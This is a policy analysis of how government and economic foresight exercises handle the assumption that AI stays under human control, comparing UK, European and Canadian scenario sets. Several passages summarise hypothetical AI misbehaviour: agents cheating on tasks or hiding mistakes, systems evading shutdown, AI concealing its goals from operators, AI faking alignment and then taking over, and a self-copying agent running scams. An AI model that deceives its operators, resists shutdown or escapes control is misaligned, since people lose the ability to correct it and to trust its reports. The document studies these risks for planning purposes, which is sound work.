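Besides leaving out the climate, the growth figures are far too optimistic about poor countries, according to Halvard Buhaug and Jonas Vestby, who research conflict and climate and compared the figures with economic history. Their 2019 paper, *Common climate impact assessments underestimate future vulnerability*, looks at the twelve countries where GDP per person was below $1,000 in 2014. The projections have these countries growing by an average of 3.2 percent a year until 2100, but they grew by 0.1 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. An income of $1,000 in 2014 would reach about $15,000 in 2100 at the projected rate, and about $1,090 at the historical one.

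Most of the gap comes from assuming that poor countries catch up with rich ones as their schools improve. All but one of the 15 projections (three teams for each of the five pathways) include strong catch-up, but Buhaug and Vestby find little evidence of it in the past. Poor countries have often grown quickly for a while and then lost the gains to a war, a political crisis, a fall in commodity prices or bad fiscal policy. The projections include none of these. Even SSP3, the gloomiest pathway, is much better than the recent past.

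The academic version of their argument, *On growth projections in the shared socioeconomic pathways* (2019), points out that the growth model suits one use of the pathways better than another. It works well for large economies, which mostly determine total emissions, but badly for poor countries, which matter much more for projecting climate change's harm to people. Someone projecting flood deaths in a country wrongly expected to become fifteen times richer will assume sea walls and hospitals that may never exist.

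According to an IAM Consortium presentation (2024), the 2023 update shows lower average GDP per person in all the scenarios and slower catching up, mainly because the new population projections are more pessimistic about education. These changes narrow the gap without adding wars or political crises to the model.

The growth figures leave out both climate damage and civil war. Impact researchers knew the climate damage was missing and made it their job to calculate it, but no later step added the effects of civil war. AI foresight has a similar gap for ordinary failures, such as agents that cheat on tasks or hide mistakes. A security institute will understandably give priority to catastrophes, and an economist who has left "AI risk" to that institute may not count the cost of checking invoices twice.

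### When the responsible agency prepares for something else

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. The 2017 public risk register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, but only up to 100 from a newly emerging infectious disease. Covid-19, which was such a disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

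Other ministries had been able to leave pandemics to the health department, which led on them. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, told the inquiry that the Treasury had made no plans for asking the whole population to stay at home for months. The inquiry found that the 2011 strategy did not adequately address the economic and social effects of responding to a pandemic. It recommended that planners consider a wider range of scenarios, and that the Cabinet Office, rather than a single lead department, take charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country.

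An economist who relies on a safety agency should therefore ask which kinds of loss of control it studies. An agency that tests for sudden escapes by AI agents may be of little help with the gradual loss of control through growing reliance on AI, and that gradual loss could matter more for a growth projection to 2045.

The comparison has weaknesses. Coronaviruses had already caused the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the MERS outbreaks from 2012, so British planners had real cases from which to build a wider range of scenarios, while there are no such cases for loss of control over AI. Much of the failure also occurred within emergency planning itself. If the Treasury had done its own pandemic study in 2015, it would probably have used the same influenza scenario. The case is a better argument for scrutinising the responsible agency than for having every ministry do the work itself.

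### When everyone does their own job well

In November 2008, on a visit to the London School of Economics, the Queen asked why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. The British Academy, Britain's national body for the humanities and social sciences, brought together experts to discuss the question. The economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy answered the Queen in a letter in July 2009.

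They wrote that many people had foreseen trouble, though nobody had predicted its exact form, timing and severity. Risk management was considered an important part of banking, and one large bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but most of their calculations covered one slice of the financial system at a time. People seemed to be doing their own jobs properly, and often well by the usual standards, but together they had allowed imbalances to build up "over which no single authority had jurisdiction".

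For example, suppose a bank plans to survive a bad year by selling £1 billion of mortgage bonds, and its risk managers correctly find that the market can absorb a sale of that size. If 50 banks have the same plan and the same bad year, they will try to sell £50 billion, and the price will collapse. Each bank's assumption was reasonable only if the others didn't rely on it too.

The assumption that AI stays under control can spread through a government in the same way. Suppose the labour ministry relies on it in its retraining plan, the finance ministry in its borrowing, and the health ministry when it closes the offices that used to process records by hand. Each may have a good reason, and each may note that the AI Security Institute deals with the risk. The government's plans for the workforce, the budget and hospitals then all depend on AI staying under control, although no minister decided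 to take that combined risk.

The letter is weaker evidence than the Covid inquiry's report. It summarises, in about three pages, a discussion among experts who were not under oath. It was also written after a disaster, so it doesn't count the years in which the same division of work among banks and regulators caused no trouble. The Bank of England had published many warnings, so a lack of them was not the main problem. Banks and regulators at least had balance sheets that someone could have added together, whereas a government would struggle to list all the plans that depend on controllable AI.

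### What a safe division requires, and how far AI foresight has got

An author can leave loss of control to another agency if that agency studies it, both analyses use some of the same variables, someone combines the results before a decision, and someone has tested whether including the omitted factor would change the projection. Climate research meets these conditions reasonably well for total emissions, and less well for the prospects of poor countries.

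Britain and the EU have bodies that work on loss of control, so the first condition is partly met there. It is more doubtful in the United States, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has other priorities. If American forecasters leave loss of control to that agency, there may be nobody working on it. Britain is weaker on ordinary failures, though it has the staff to study them. *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study that the AI Security Institute ran alongside the government's Future of Work Unit to measure how much AI raises workers' productivity. A follow-up could measure how much of that gain workers lose by checking what the AI did.

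The second condition is harder. Climate teams exchange figures that they can all use, such as population, GDP, tonnes of carbon dioxide and degrees of warming. Economists and AI safety researchers have no such shared variables. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A safety tester can't do much with either figure, and would want to know how many agents are running, how many can spend money or change software without a person's approval, and how long a faulty one could run before anybody noticed. Safety test results, such as the share of trials in which a model leaves its sandbox, are just as hard for an economist to use. Even two or three agreed variables would help, and the number of agents that act without approval would be a sensible first choice.

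Britain has several places where someone could recombine the results. The Government Office for Science developed its 2030 scenarios with the security institute, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. A parliamentary committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), is addressed to the AI minister, who serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Jade Leung, vice-chair of the AI Security Institute, is also security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced on 30 November that Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee covering both the opportunities of AI and its safe management. These links are all recent, and a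 shared official or committee helps only if the results it receives fit together.

For the choice between rapid and staged deployment, economists can estimate how good each policy is if control holds, and safety researchers can estimate the chance of failure. Valuing the failures themselves takes both kinds of knowledge, so both groups can easily leave it out, even though the break-even probability depends heavily on it.

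Economists may also use only the part of a result that is most useful to them. In their November letter, the directors of the security institute wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues would probably require such systems, so an economist could reasonably cite the letter when assigning that scenario a higher probability. The economist would then also have to consider the directors' other finding, that nobody has reliable evidence that safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, because using only the first finding would raise the expected growth rate and leave out the reason to doubt it.

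AI foresight is furthest behind on the fourth condition. Some economists have built loss of control, or the cost of oversight, into theoretical growth models. The equivalent of the climate test would be to take a published jobs or growth projection, work out how its level of AI use would affect control, and rerun the projection with the result.

With invented numbers, suppose economists project that 100 million AI agents will add 10 percent to GDP. They pass the number of agents to a safety team, which estimates that incidents and extra checking at that scale would cost 4 percent of GDP, leaving a net gain of 6 percent. Firms that have had bad experiences then withdraw 30 million of the agents, which cuts the gross gain to 7 percent. If the cost rises with the square of the number of agents, because they interfere with one another, the cost falls to about 2 percent and the net gain is about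 5 percent. The first rerun, which cut the gain from 10 to 6 percent, is enough to show that the projection can't leave out loss of control. If the safety team had put the cost at 0.1 percent, the economists could have kept their figure, recorded the test, and stopped there.

Such a test would cover only recoverable failures. Nobody could sensibly subtract a permanent loss of control from GDP, so the safety team would have to give the economists a probability, or a range if its members disagreed, to print next to the growth figure. The modellers would also have less time to correct a mistake than climate researchers do. Emissions from an overoptimistic growth path warm the planet over decades, so climate modellers can revise their figures several times. If firms deploy agents as quickly as the extreme scenario assumes, the growth and the failures could arrive in the same year.

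## Choosing a treatment and reporting the result

If a ministry can't get a usable estimate from another agency of how likely humans are to lose control of AI, it still has to decide how to treat control in its own exercise. It can assume that AI stays under human control and state that assumption, or keep the same baseline and add a single stress test. With more effort, it can run the whole analysis twice, once assuming control holds and once assuming it fails, or vary controllability along with several other uncertainties.

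### Four treatments of one plan

Suppose a benefits agency employs 10,000 caseworkers, who each handle ten claims a week and cost £50,000 a year. The agency wants to know how many caseworkers it could replace with AI agents by 2030, and its analysts consider three levels of AI capability. They also consider a failure in which the agents start approving false claims against instructions, and the agency has to switch them all off for eight weeks while engineers look for the fault. The remaining caseworkers keep working at their usual pace. All the figures are invented.

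| AI capability in 2030 | Caseworkers replaced | Yearly saving if the agents stay in service | Claims waiting after an eight-week shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | £100 million | 160,000 |
| Medium | 5,000 | £250 million | 400,000 |
| High | 8,000 | £400 million | 640,000 |

In the bottom row, the 8,000 missing caseworkers would have handled 80,000 claims a week, which makes 640,000 over eight weeks.

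Analysts who assume constant control and disclose that assumption would publish the first three columns, with a sentence saying that the savings require agents that stay in service. This takes almost no extra work, and it is enough for a finance director who only wants to know the largest possible saving. The result can mislead if readers forget the sentence or if the analysts ignore the cost of keeping the agents under control. If 1,000 caseworkers have to stay on to check the agents' decisions, the saving at high capability falls to £350 million even without any failure.

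Running the analysis both ways adds the last column and doubles the runs from three to six. That column shows that the backlog grows in proportion to the saving, so the plan that looks best in the third column is also the most exposed. Only control changes within each pair of runs, so readers can see exactly what control contributes. But the method works only for failures after which the same measures still make sense, so the analysts would have to cover a permanent loss of control separately. Some readers will also assume that the two runs in a pair are equally likely.

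A stress test adds just one run, which produces the backlog of 640,000 claims in the bottom right corner. A minister could find that number alarming without knowing the probability of a shutdown, and might decide to keep another 2,000 caseworkers. That would cost £100 million a year and cut the backlog to 480,000. However, the people who design a stress test can choose a mild one. A two-day shutdown would leave only 32,000 claims waiting, and the agency could truthfully say it had tested its plan. It is safer for someone outside the team to choose the failure before anyone has seen the results.

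The agency may be just as unsure about the number of claims, the price of agents and whether courts will let agents decide cases. Suppose its analysts treat control as one more critical uncertainty. With two outcomes for each of these four factors and three levels of capability, there are 48 combinations, and the analysts would have to choose perhaps five to write up. These scenarios can show how problems combine, for example when a shutdown coincides with a recession that doubles the number of claims. But because several things change at once, readers can't tell how much of the backlog is due to the shutdown.

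| Treatment | Runs in the example | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fix control and disclose it | 3 | The answer matters only if control holds |
| Fixed baseline with one stress test | 4 | Somebody is about to approve a particular plan |
| Control holding and control failing | 6 | A recoverable failure would affect the options differently |
| Control as a critical uncertainty | 48 possible, about 5 written up | Many departments will share one set of scenarios |

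### How the UK scenarios came about

The UK Government Office for Science chose to vary human control of AI across the scenarios that it wants all departments to use as a common baseline. It developed the first set quickly in 2023 to have it ready for the AI Safety Summit that November. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how the team selected the scenarios. The team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. It then gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations.

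To shorten the list, the team compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes all eight combinations that contain both, so a few such judgements can determine most of what is left. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted, and the team kept the five that they considered most diverse and informative.

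The experts weren't voting on probability, so the share of scenarios with a given outcome isn't an estimate of how likely that outcome is. Two of the five scenarios in the 2026 set have a security score of 1 or 2, but that doesn't mean the office sees a 40 percent chance of poor security.

For the new set, the Government Office for Science uses six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Labour displacement used to be part of adoption. The office updated four of its five existing scenarios and replaced the fifth with a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth, instead of filtering a new list of combinations. The project team included staff of the AI Security Institute, 13 government bodies contributed to the workshops, and the outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the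 economist Anton Korinek. Safety specialists and economists therefore worked on the same document, which is one of the conditions for dividing the work safely.

The scores from 1 to 5 are relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than today's, and a security score of 5 still allows some malicious use.

The office gives no likelihoods, so a department can't use its five futures to calculate a plan's expected cost, but it can check whether the plan would work in all five, as the office intends. The office also suggests testing plans against shocks, including the failure of policies that everybody expects to work. One of its examples is a system of safety checks agreed between governments and AI developers, which might fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system for every possible use. A department that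 prefers a fixed baseline could use that example as its stress test.

The scenarios also assume no policy intervention by the UK government, so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. The rule is sensible, but the office doesn't seem to apply it consistently. In Augmented Growth, the only scenario with a security score of 5, allies including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which Britain belongs to, have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain appears to have joined these standards already, so officials can't use this scenario to find out what it would gain by joining.

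### Control and malicious use on one axis

At the bottom of the security axis, AI systems often evade human control, and malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread. At the top, systems do what people intend, and both problems are less frequent and less severe. The axis has four components: alignment, control, interpretability (how well people can understand a system's reasoning) and malicious use. In 2023, the office placed misuse under the use of AI, separately from safety. Its list of changes includes renaming "safety" as "security" but not moving misuse there.

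A security score of 3 could therefore describe well-controlled AI that criminals use heavily, or AI that nobody abuses but that often escapes its operators' control. These two situations call for different policies. A government might respond to criminal use by restricting access to dangerous models and strengthening the computer systems of hospitals and banks. It needs monitoring and a reliable way to shut agents down if the problem is that they escape.

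Some policies would reduce the risk from either misuse or misalignment and increase the other. The office's analysis gives the example of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Outsiders can examine these models more thoroughly, which helps them find misalignment, but users can easily remove the safeguards. Banning such models could reduce misuse while making misalignment harder to detect, and the score might not change.

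Better control can even make misuse worse, because an agent that follows instructions reliably is more useful to a fraudster. In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), a report on a Canadian exercise, Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect reliable control to encourage people to adopt AI, and they list misuse among the problems that remain when control is good.

The office has reasons to prefer a single axis for misuse and loss of control. Adding another would double the number of possible combinations, and real incidents often involve both problems, as when a criminal hijacks somebody else's agent. The scenario texts also distinguish the two problems. Open Frontier, for instance, describes attacks by states and criminals, and then rogue systems that escaped control through misalignment, sabotage or a chain of failures among agents. The single axis therefore obscures the difference mainly for readers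 who rely on the scores and charts. The office could fix most of this by keeping one axis for choosing scenarios and giving each scenario two scores, one for control and one for misuse.

Gradual loss of control is harder to find. The Transformation Economy scenario has a security score of 4, and its AI systems generally do what their operators want. But in the section on labour displacement, managers override AI less and less, which slowly erodes human influence over decisions. Looking ahead to 2040, the office expects people to become "increasingly disempowered" even if the systems remain secure. An analyst who used security scores to identify futures with good control would include this scenario, even though collective control weakens in it.

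### Whether control fails only at the highest capability

The rogue systems in Open Frontier evade shutdown even though that scenario has a capability score of only 1, so the office doesn't limit failures of control to the most capable AI.

However, the set has no scenario in which AI can do most remote jobs and people control it badly. Both scenarios with the middle capability score of 3 have high security scores, 5 and 4. Many departments would find the missing scenario especially useful. The office describes this level of capability as a continuation of current trends, and it is high enough for a benefits agency to replace thousands of caseworkers with AI. A failure of control at this level could also be mild enough that the agency would still be processing claims afterwards.

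In 2023, two scenarios had the highest capability score, 5, but their safety scores differed. Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 1 for safety, and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scored 4. The office merged them into Take-Off because they overlapped, and gave the new scenario a security score of 1. The two original scenarios also differed greatly in who had access to AI and how much people used it, so comparing them would not have isolated the effect of safety. Both also included risks from misalignment. Still, the merger removed the only scenario in which the most capable systems had a good safety score.

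The office defends the pattern by arguing that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, which is a reasonable view of what is typical. But it also says the scenarios should challenge its readers' thinking, and a future in which superhuman AI is well controlled would challenge those who expect disaster.

Assumptions about control also affect the employment results. The office expects firms to give secure systems more autonomy, and so replace more workers, and to supervise less secure systems more closely. The very poor security in Take-Off should therefore protect some jobs, but the scenario has the maximum score for labour displacement because the AI conceals its goals and firms trust it. If the same AI had failed in public, firms would presumably have kept more people. A department that used Take-Off's unemployment figures would therefore be assuming that a failure of control goes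 undetected.

### Two other sets of scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios with two endings each. Its fastest scenario, also called Take-off, has a single course until early 2030, by which time AI systems run entire organisations. In one ending, the systems continue to serve human welfare. In the other, they were only pretending to serve it, and in 2032 they assassinate or extort political leaders and take over.

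The story's two endings come close to running the analysis twice at very high capability, once with control holding and once with it failing. The endings are identical up to 2030, so nobody in the story could have been sure by then which one was coming. A government that waited for clear evidence would have acted too late. Even the good ending isn't a clear case of control holding, because people feel they are no longer in charge and the AI systems sometimes put their own interest in mathematics ahead of human needs.

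The Centre for Future Generations published its selection method. The team chose nine yes-or-no parameters, which give 512 combinations. One parameter is whether anyone knows a method that keeps AI systems aligned when people can no longer judge the systems' work. Safeguards against misuse are a separate parameter. The team discarded every combination in which no such alignment method exists and AI doesn't greatly speed up AI research, because it considered alignment less critical in those futures. This removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. As a result, AI greatly speeds up AI research in every remaining combination where alignment is unsolved. The team's rule created this pattern, so it isn't evidence that weaker AI is easy to control. Like the UK office, the centre chose not to give likelihoods.

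Diplomacy, another of the centre's scenarios, includes a failure that people survive. An AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams, before its developer and the US military shut it down. The incident frightens governments into jointly funding alignment research, and in one ending they sign a treaty that requires licences for advanced AI. An exercise that assumes AI stays under human control leaves out all of these events. If its authors expect governments to regulate AI only after a serious incident, they can't include the regulation without the incident.

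The Canadian exercise was much smaller. In March 2025, about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry met for a day in Ottawa at the invitation of the Privy Council Office and the think tank CIGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota made controllability a separate variable with two values. They selected five of the 30 possible combinations of these values with five paths for AI capability and three possibilities for the number of leading developers.

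Three of the five involve superintelligence. In one, it escapes control and threatens humanity's existence. In the other two, people control it, and the danger is war between rival powers or tyranny by whoever owns the only such system. The authors write that human control of superintelligence "seems highly unlikely", at least if it arrives soon, but they include it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. This is a good example of fixing control as an assumption and disclosing it, since readers learn what the assumption is, why the authors make it, and how unlikely they think it is to hold.

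| | UK, 2026 | Centre for Future Generations | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of control | Part of a security score | Alignment, separate from misuse | A variable of its own |
| Possible combinations | 64, with two outcomes each | 512 | 30 |
| Futures written up | 5 | 5, with two endings each | 5 |
| Highest capability with control holding | None | One ending, in part | Two |
| Control failing at lower capability | Open Frontier | The Nova incident | None |

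The bottom right corner is zero because Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately left out weaker AI that people can't control. Control seemed more feasible to them for such systems. They also expected people to adopt controllable systems more widely, which would create greater problems of misuse and systemic vulnerability. But a benefits agency that planned with the Canadian set would never consider an eight-week shutdown.

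### Questioning optimistic assumptions

Whichever treatment an author chooses, some hopeful assumptions will probably remain. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, the AI Futures Project, suggests a way to find them. It advises anyone who proposes an AI policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better. It also advises them to keep asking what happens next, whether all the people and organisations in the story are already doing what best serves their interests, and "what if" questions such as "What if alignment is significantly harder than I expect?"

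In the benefits agency's stress test, the optimistic assumption is that engineers repair the agents within eight weeks. The supplier may earn more by launching its next product than by repairing an old one, so it might assign only a few engineers to the repair. If the repair took 24 weeks, 1.92 million claims would be waiting. The agency could respond by adding a penalty for long outages to the contract, which it would have had no reason to do while it assumed the repair would take eight weeks.

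The project tried the method on its own work. Its staff were writing a story in which the US and China agree to pause AI development, and noticed that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement didn't exist yet. They revised the story to include a crash programme to develop it. An author who assumes that AI stays under control can look for missing steps in the same way.

The project acknowledges the drawbacks. A detailed story can make its future seem likelier than it is, and readers can't tell which details the conclusion depends on. A commenter on the post objects that governments often act on their leaders' whims rather than national interest. A story in which a policy works is only a minimum requirement, since the same policy could fail in many others. But the exercise takes little effort, and the project's view is that even a one-page scenario is better than none.

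### Where the condition has to appear

Most readers of a foresight exercise see only its title, its summary and perhaps a chart pasted into a slide, so the condition that AI stays under control has to appear in those places too.

For the benefits agency, the title could be "Savings from AI agents that stay in service, 2026–2030". The summary should state the condition in the same sentence as the main figure, because people who quote a figure often copy only that sentence. People also copy charts without the text around them, so the axis label should read "Yearly saving if the agents stay in service". The authors should also check whether each recommendation depends on the condition. "Replace 5,000 caseworkers by 2029" does and should include it, while "Train all staff to recognise false claims" is good advice either way.

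Qualifications can disappear the first time somebody repeats a finding. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main conclusion is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including "the possibility" that human-level AI or superintelligence arrives within five years. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, reports them as concluding that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. The difference is small, and the writer may have meant the same thing, but someone who reads only the second version could easily take it for a forecast.

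A document can also state a condition and then leave it out of its own summaries. In an annex, the UK office summarises its three levels of AI capability and says that departments can use these summaries in isolation. The summary of the highest level describes AI compressing decades of scientific breakthroughs into years, but omits the hidden goals that the AI has in Take-Off. The office's table of economic assumptions lists transformative productivity gains and rapid growth for Take-Off, but doesn't mention that the AI deceives its operators. An economist who worked from these two pages would produce a projection that assumes humans keep control of AI, even though the scenarios were designed to vary that assumption.

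The health department adapted the scenarios for its own planning and redefined security as whether governance can manage risk without making the country less competitive. That definition doesn't mention control. The department kept Take-Off as one of its three scenarios, so its planners could still come across the problem of control, but only in the scenario's story.

The agency's main finding shows how much the wording matters. A bad version would be:

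> AI agents will save the agency £400 million a year by 2030.

This presents the highest of three figures as a forecast. A footnote saying that "results are subject to uncertainty, including AI safety risks" would hardly help, because readers couldn't tell what might go wrong or how much it would matter. A better version is:

> Replacing 8,000 caseworkers with AI agents would save £400 million a year from 2030 if AI becomes highly capable and the agents stay in service. An eight-week shutdown would leave 640,000 claims waiting. We have not estimated how likely a shutdown is.

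The condition comes before the figure, so anyone who quotes the whole first sentence has to include it. The second sentence describes what a failure would look like, and the third keeps readers from assuming that the authors consider it negligible. This wording is longer than the one-line disclaimer that some economists think is enough, but it still fits at the top of a summary. Journalists will want something shorter, so the agency should write the short version itself: "AI agents could save £400 million a year if they stay in service."

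Before publishing, the authors can give the summary to a colleague who hasn't seen the rest and ask what would make the main figure wrong. If the colleague can't answer, the summary needs another draft.

### A short review checklist

1. What does the exercise mean by control, and up to what date and level of AI capability does it assume that control holds?
2. Could a plausible chance of failure change the choice between the options? If so, did the authors analyse at least one failure?
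3. Who chose that failure, and had they already seen the results?
4. Can readers tell loss of control from malicious use, and does the exercise cover gradual loss of control?
5. Are there two futures with the same AI capability but different degrees of control?
6. When the authors dropped a combination, was it implausible or just less interesting to them?
7. If another agency is responsible for loss of control, who has combined its findings with these?
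8. Is the condition in the title, in the same sentence as the main figure, on every chart, and in each recommendation that depends on it?
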